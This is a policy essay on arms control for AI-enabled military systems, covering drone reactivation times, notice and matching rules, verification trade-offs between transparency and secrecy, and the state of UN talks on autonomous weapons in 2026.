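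### When one side needs 2 days and the other 20

Two states that disable their systems in different ways will probably take different amounts of time to restore them. In a hypothetical case, country A has deleted the targeting software from its drones and switched them off. It needs a day to assemble its crews and another to reload the software. Country B has removed a processor from each of its drones and needs 20 days to restore them. Both countries take a day to detect a reactivation and three more to assess it.

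If A starts secretly, it is ready on day 2, while B is still deciding what the evidence means. B begins work on day 4 and is ready on day 24, so it is exposed for 22 days.

B is at a disadvantage even if it reactivates first. A notices on day 1, decides on day 4 and is ready on day 6, which leaves B exposed for 14 days until its own drones are ready. To avoid this, B would have to begin 18 days before A does, so it has a strong reason to start at the first sign of trouble, hide the work, or secretly keep some drones ready. B might also bomb A's depots with other weapons before A can finish. A may be tempted to attack while it still has the advantage.

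Karas considered a nuclear version of this problem. American bombers could return to alert within days, faster than Russian crews could put warheads back on their missiles, so the bombers might attack the missile bases before the crews finished. He thought Russia's other nuclear weapons would deter such an attack, unless those were off alert too. Country B has this protection only if it has other strong forces.

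The table shows how notice and equal reactivation times would change B's position. Where A gives notice, B starts work at once.

| Illustrative case | A ready | B ready | B exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needs 2 days, B needs 20; A starts secretly | Day 2 | Day 24 | 22 days |
| Same times; A gives notice as it starts | Day 2 | Day 20 | 18 days |
| Same times; A gives notice 18 days before it starts | Day 20 | Day 20 | 0 |
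| Both need 20 days; A starts secretly | Day 20 | Day 24 | 4 days |
| Both need 20 days; A gives notice as it starts | Day 20 | Day 20 | 0 |

A long notice period would protect B only if A kept its promise. If A expected an attack within a week, it would be unlikely to wait 18 days before starting two days of work. Equal physical delays are more reliable, because they limit B's exposure to four days even when A cheats. Negotiators should therefore slow A down, for example by having it remove a part from each drone as well. Cutting B's time to two days would also make the times equal, but neither side would then have enough warning.

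Equal restoration times for whole fleets would not be enough. Suppose countries A and B both need 20 days to restore 2,000 drones, but A restores 100 a day while B has to wait for parts and finishes them all on the last day. After 5 days, A will have 500 drones ready, which is a militarily significant number, and B will have none.

Equal times are hardest to arrange when the two sides depend on different kinds of systems. If A relies on a command system, which is hard to slow down, B might ask to keep enough of its drones ready to protect itself. Alternatively, the two sides might accept a narrower agreement that excludes command systems.

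Any balance would also change over time. Ford predicted a competition in faster re-alerting, which could easily happen with drones. A separate targeting module would make a drone easy to disable but also quick to restore, and a state could make restoring it even faster by practising the refitting or redesigning the parts to click into place.

### Notice, reasons and stages

The following rules are inferences from the case above, with nuclear precedents where they exist, since nobody in the nuclear debate wrote a re-alerting plan for AI.

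A government that decided to restore its systems would have to tell the other parties before work began, and say how many it would restore, where, and why. Any unannounced work would then be a breach in itself, so the other side would not need three days to decide what it meant. If both sides needed 20 days to restore their systems, a secret start would leave the slower side exposed for one day instead of four. The United States and Russia have similar agreements to notify each other of missile tests. But a notice is useful only if it reaches the people watching the sensors. Norway's warning about its research rocket in 1995 did not reach them.

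The agreement would also need to list permitted reasons for reactivating. Without any, a country attacked by an outsider would have to break the agreement to defend itself, but an agreement that allowed every reason would restrain nobody. A workable list might include an armed attack, another party's unannounced reactivation, and a declared exercise with a small number of systems. The reason given could determine how soon the government has to disable its systems again, but it should not determine whether others may respond, because no committee could judge within days whether it was genuine.

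Governments may also want to reactivate systems as a signal. In October 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that he might intervene alone on Egypt's side in its war with Israel, and the United States raised its nuclear alert level to deter him. An agreement is unlikely to stop governments from signaling this way, but it could let them do so with only a partial reactivation by dividing the return to readiness into stages.

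For example, a side with a fleet of 2,000 drones might reactivate 200 in the first stage, then pause for five days. This would show resolve without creating the 500 ready drones that the other side fears. According to Ford, Blair once made a related argument about nuclear forces. He argued that a crisis would probably develop in phases, and that the forces readied in one phase would help steady the next.

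A state could ignore the pause, so negotiators should not count it as part of the reactivation time. The pause is still useful because skipping it would reveal the state's intentions. If 20 crews restored 100 drones a day, the owner would pass 200 after two days and reach 500 after five. The other side would then have up to three more days to act on an unmistakable breach. If the owner could unlock the whole fleet in an hour, the stages would be meaningless.

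### A matching right and an exemption for defences

Once one side gives notice that it is reactivating, or is detected doing so without notice, the other should have the right to begin restoring its own systems immediately, without having to prove a violation. Otherwise a state that obeys the rules loses time to one that does not. In the 20-day case, this right removes the slower side's exposure if the side that reactivates first gives honest notice.

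If matching the other side's reactivation became automatic, it would resemble the mobilisations of 1914. Each side should therefore be allowed but not required to match, and only up to the number of systems that the first side has announced or visibly restored. With three parties, matching could also set off a chain. If A reactivates because of a threat from C, B could match A, and C could then match B. One way to stop this would be to ban matching a reactivation that was itself a match.

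Exempting defensive systems would reduce the pressure to match a reactivation. In the original example, reactivation had to take more than 18 days, mainly because B needed 14 days to prepare its defences. If the agreement let B keep those defences ready at all times, a delay of just over four days would be enough. B could also wait out its exposed period more safely, without having to strike first.

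Ford's remedy for the nuclear problem is similar. He would leave the missiles on alert but improve missile defences and protect the command system, so leaders would feel less need to launch quickly. One American view at the EastWest Institute meeting was that preparations for using weapons should be unnecessary in a crisis, or should at least have little effect on its course.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as defensive. A drone built to ram other drones might attack a lorry if its owner changed the software. A strong defence can also help an aggressor, who could strike first and then shoot down the few weapons fired in retaliation. Exempting only fixed guns and short-range interceptors would reduce both problems, though it might leave an army on the move without protection.

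### Talking during a reactivation and standing down afterwards

The parties would need a way to talk before they acted on an alarm. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and later added centres for exchanging notices about missiles. In 1998 and 2000 they agreed to create a joint centre for sharing early-warning data, but it never opened, partly because of secrecy. An agreement on AI should therefore require a working channel between the parties before any systems are disabled.

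The rules could require talks within 24 hours of a notice or an alarm. Technicians who know the equipment should take part, because they may be able to establish, for example, that someone opened a cabinet to replace a fan. But the talks should not suspend the right to match, because a state that needed only two days to restore its drones could finish before the talks ended.

Standing down after a crisis reverses the race problem, because each side will be afraid to disable its systems first. If A and B still need different amounts of time to reactivate, A should go first because it risks less. If B then broke its promise to follow, A could detect this, decide how to respond and be ready again within six days, whereas B would need 24 days if the roles were reversed.

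Smaller steps would reduce the risk for both sides. They could disable their drones in ten batches of 200, with inspectors checking each batch before the next, so that neither was ever more than 200 drones behind. Kristensen and McKinzie designed the first phase of their nuclear plan with a similar aim. That phase would take two-thirds of the American Minuteman missiles and all of Russia's SS-19s off alert, leaving the United States with 660 warheads on alert and Russia with 700.

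The last step would be to measure the reactivation times again, because the crews will have had practice. If reactivation now takes 12 days instead of 20, the agreement no longer provides the intended warning time, and the owner would have to accept a method of disabling its drones that takes longer to reverse.

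## What states would accept: secrecy, certainty and the form of an agreement

Foreign observers have to watch a force's crews at work to confirm how long it needs to return to readiness. They would see how many crews a base has, where it keeps the spare parts and which task holds up all the others. These facts would also help an enemy bomb the base, so a government that intends to comply may still refuse to let the observers in.

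### The price of openness

Arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use the conflict between verification and secrecy to explain why arms control is rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The conflict is sharpest when satellites cannot show whether the rival is complying and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

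A simple condition follows from this argument. An agreement is possible only if

**access the inspecting state needs ≤ access the inspected state will tolerate**

Suppose two states each want 12 inspections a year of the other's depots but will accept only 8 of their own depots. Both would be better off with an agreement and neither plans to cheat, but no number of inspections is acceptable to both.

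Proof of compliance with a warning-time limit is itself a military secret, whereas a count of missiles need not expose a weakness. If inspectors confirm that 2,000 drones at a known depot need 20 days to become ready, the rival learns where the drones are and how long they will be unusable.

### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have tried to explain with two variables why states accept inspectors for some weapons and not for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its owner develops and deploys it, and how fast the owner could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see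 more of what the agreement does not cover when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these variables to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of the technologies changed category over time and count as two cases each, for a total of 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
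| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, the strictest with intrusive inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no international system for checking compliance.

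Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked to inspect space-launch sites as well, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets were much easier to tell apart, because missiles were in hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites had also improved by then, but Vaynman and Volpe note that American intelligence credited the physical differences between the rockets.

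Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times once the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration thought inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much.

This pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Vaynman and Volpe themselves assigned the categories, the dead zone contains only five cases, and they do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, so AI is not one of the 24. They still expect military AI to fall into the dead zone.

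AI-enabled systems probably do not all belong in the dead zone to the same degree, although where each one falls is a matter of inference. Small drones belong there because an armed one may differ little from a hobbyist's. A large drone with visible weapon mountings is closer to a warship. Under a warning-time limit, inspectors need to tell a disabled drone from a ready one rather than a military drone from a civilian one, and a missing processor makes that much easier than a software lock does. If the owner stores the disabled drones in a depot used for nothing else, inspectors will also see fewer unrelated secrets. An owner can therefore move its drones some way out of the dead zone by choosing how to disable and store them, though keeping them together in a depot creates a target.

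Command software is the worst case on both variables. The same language model can plan a delivery route or an air strike, and the servers that run it may also hold war plans.

Data centres are harder to classify, and Daley puts them between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is easy to recognise from its power supply and cooling, but it may serve a commercial laboratory, an intelligence agency and an army in the same week. An inspector checking which of them used it will learn something about all three.

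Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how they use AI than to limit what they possess. Checking use requires less access than checking possession but, like Gubrud and Altmann's records of attacks, it gives no warning.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley accepts that sensors and automated analysis can reduce the need for inspectors on site, but argues that the same tools also extract more secrets from whatever the inspected state provides. Routine reports on a data centre's computing could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of faulty chips could show how reliable a country's computing would be in an emergency. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, even a narrow report might reveal when the next model is due. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data years later,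 with better AI.

Daley describes how this can become a cycle. A state that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. The rival asks for more access, which strengthens the original fear. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement can cite the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more access. He concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement less likely.

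The earlier example shows when this happens. Each state wanted 12 inspections a year of the other and would tolerate 8 of itself. Suppose better software lets inspectors reach the same confidence with 6. The two sides could then agree if nothing else changed. But if the software also doubles what inspectors learn about other matters on each visit, each state will tolerate only 4, and the two sides still can't agree. Better monitoring helps only when it increases the evidence of compliance more than it increases exposure, and Daley gives no reason to rule that out.

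His remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. Inspectors would use channels that separate the compliance result from everything else, rather than promise to ignore what they should not see. The body running the system would specify what each channel could reveal, test how much leaked through repeated queries or when combined with other data, and limit how long it kept the information. The inspected state could check what the body had collected, kept and passed on.

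At a drone depot, for example, a device might report once a day that all 2,000 seals were intact, without revealing where any drone was or when guards opened the doors. An alarm would have to reveal more, because the other side would need to know how many seals had broken.

There is little evidence yet that filterability works on the necessary scale. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but he regards its use against a hostile state as conjecture. The rules also could not stop a rival from using spies and satellites to fill in what the filter removed.

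Filterability would probably help more with data centres than with disabled drones. A laboratory can show that it stayed below a computing limit without explaining how it trains its models. But the owner of a drone force has to show that restoring it takes 20 days, and its rival will want to know why. If the owner explains that every drone needs work on one scarce machine, the rival learns which machine to bomb. If the owner withholds the reason, the rival cannot judge whether a second machine would cut the delay to 10 days.

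### Three inspections or seven

Even with a perfect filter, the two sides would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical expert. The two governments did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

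The four extra visits might have improved the chances of finding a secret test. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 unexplained tremors occur in a year, that one of them is a secret test and that inspectors choose sites at random. Inspectors would have a 15 per cent chance of finding the test with three visits and a 35 per cent chance with seven. If five of the 20 were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 60 and 92 per cent.

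Seven visits are clearly better than three, but we cannot tell from the calculation whether three are enough. One government may accept 15 per cent because it thinks a single secret test would help its rival little and exposure would badly harm that rival, while another may find 92 per cent too low.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, but politicians choose within that range and can exploit honest uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents and supporters of a test ban both relied on real physics, but opponents assumed conditions in which this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

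The 95 per cent standard in the earlier sampling example is also a choice. It required 57 inspections of a 1,000-drone fleet, whereas an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50 restored drones takes 31 and a 99 per cent chance takes 86. A government that secretly wanted the talks to fail could insist on 99 per cent, expecting the other side to refuse.

Daley would make this harder by having specialists test ways of cheating before the negotiators take fixed positions. The specialists would agree in advance on what a cheat might try, disclose who paid for the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty but not instructions for evasion. A precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods later used to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI, perhaps beginning with unofficial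 exercises.

### What each form of agreement can verify

States that cannot agree on inspections may still agree on less demanding measures. The table applies the evidence from earlier sections to disabled drones.

| Form | What a rival can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral steps answered in kind | Large movements, such as drones leaving a front-line base | Missing parts, software and anything else indoors |
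| Exchanged notices and observed exercises | Whether announced events take place, and how long a refit takes in a demonstration | Unannounced work, and how fast a hurried crew could go |
| Bilateral deal with inspections | Declared numbers, missing parts and seals, with sensors between visits | Undeclared drones and hidden copies of software |
| Multilateral treaty | The same if the parties accept inspections; often only what states report about themselves | The same gaps, plus whatever states leave out of their reports |

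A unilateral step, like Bush's stand-down of the bombers in 1991, avoids the secrecy problem because no government has to admit inspectors. But without inspectors, a government will take only steps it could safely take even if its rival did nothing in return. It might move old drones to a distant depot, but it would be unlikely to disable the command system its war plans depend on.

Notices and observed exercises reveal a little more, but the owner still chooses what to show. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, concludes that reporting duties, and checks triggered automatically by agreed events, are the arms control measures most likely to transfer to AI. They think deep access to AI systems and training data would be much harder to introduce. They write about advanced civilian models, and armed forces would probably be even more reluctant.

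The same study scores verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on six features that include the number of ways to check compliance, how far inspectors can go, and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scores 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7. All three were agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.8, although the weapons it covers are at least as frightening. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry between the superpowers, each of which had the motive and the ability to demand strict checks from the other.

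That explanation does not cover every case. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and a group of larger powers, under which only Iran's programme was open to inspection, has the fourth-highest score, 48.8. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose. But they suggest that a treaty with many members is unlikely to include the intrusive checks a warning-time limit needs.

A bilateral deal would not bind other countries. If the United States and China disabled their drones, Russia could keep its own ready, and either party might then ask to exempt enough drones to deal with Russia. An exemption of 500 drones would equal the militarily significant number in the earlier examples and make the limit pointless. Daley raises a related problem with his reciprocal-warning deal, which would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

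### Starting without a treaty

Kristensen and McKinzie propose moving through these forms in order. Their five-phase plan for American and Russian nuclear forces ends with a treaty.

1. The two governments jointly assess how ready their forces are and how their leaders would consult in a crisis. They also discuss missile defences, a particular Russian concern, and work towards presidential statements on de-alerting.
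2. The presidents issue the statements. Military observers attend events such as submarine and mobile missile deployments, and weapons laboratories work together on ways to verify that a missile is off alert.
3. Negotiators choose a few types of weapon that are easy to verify and that each side can take off alert without upsetting its plans. They settle a timetable, data exchanges and inspection rules, which the governments adopt by executive order.
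4. Both sides take those weapons off alert and keep the rest ready. Inspectors gain experience, and the governments try to win over their armed forces and legislatures.
5. The two sides extend the limits to all strategic forces and write them into a treaty.

The order of the phases helps with the secrecy problem because engineers can find out what a seal or sensor reveals before anyone attaches it to a real weapon. The first weapons to come off alert are ones neither side fears losing, so a verification failure in phase four would be embarrassing but not dangerous.

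A version for AI-enabled systems is easy to imagine, although Kristensen and McKinzie do not discuss one. Two governments might first agree on what counts as ready for one type of drone. Their engineers could then try to defeat each other's seals on empty airframes, while observers timed crews refitting a few drones. Next, each side could disable 200 of its 2,000 drones at a single depot and admit inspectors only there. At this stage the limit would give almost no warning, because each side would still have 1,800 drones ready, but it would test whether inspectors could do the work and whether each side could tolerate their presence.

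The plan has weak points. Its early phases are easy to reverse, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day. Kristensen and McKinzie knew of no Russian interest in lowering alert levels even in 2012, when New START gave both countries inspections and regular data to build on. Nobody has carried out the plan. An AI version would face a further problem, because drones change faster than missiles. If the first four phases took six years, the two sides might have practised on a type of drone that neither still used.

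### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues write in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades. They also sorted 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, drawn from an Uppsala University database, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only consult one another about concerns. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

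By their count, states made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures don't account for how important each agreement was. Compliance may also be easier to check without oversight than one would expect. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, but governments could still see each other's battleships. Disabled drones and command software are much less visible, so under an agreement on them with no oversight, states would have to rely on each other's promises.

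The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its review conference in November 2026 agreed to spend two years preparing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews, a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" for this work, and that the United States and Russia opposed the binding agreement that most countries wanted. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out that any one country can block a result, because the convention works by consensus.

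Nothing in the drafts suggests that the instrument will deal with readiness. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, has no provision for inspections, verification between states, notice before fielding or a minimum time to readiness. Under the draft, states should make sure they can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner", but this refers to stopping a weapon already in use. The draft also encourages states to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

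The group changed the text before adopting it on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report significantly watered down. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, the group's chair said the final version covers a description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability. He did not mention verification or readiness.

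Supporters of a strong treaty have not made verification a priority either. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two additions to the July draft, neither of which includes a means of checking compliance. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

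The choice of forum helps explain this. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) observes that the CCW steers discussion towards humanitarian law, which governs how states fight. A warning-time limit applies before fighting starts. The draft also covers only autonomous weapons, which it defines much as the US directive does, so a command system like Maven would fall outside it.

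Under the December draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The experts had provisionally agreed on this wording. It could still be useful to negotiators of a warning-time limit, because a notice period would need a similar rule for deciding when a system is new. However, each state would carry out the review itself and would not have to tell anyone the result.

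Tefera and colleagues recommend bypassing the consensus rule, as states did with cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of governments began negotiating outside the CCW. They committed themselves to a goal, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and invited campaigners. Their convention has 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for countries that stay out, but it gives no warning of what those countries are doing. A warning-time limit agreed this way would therefore work only between rivals that both joined.
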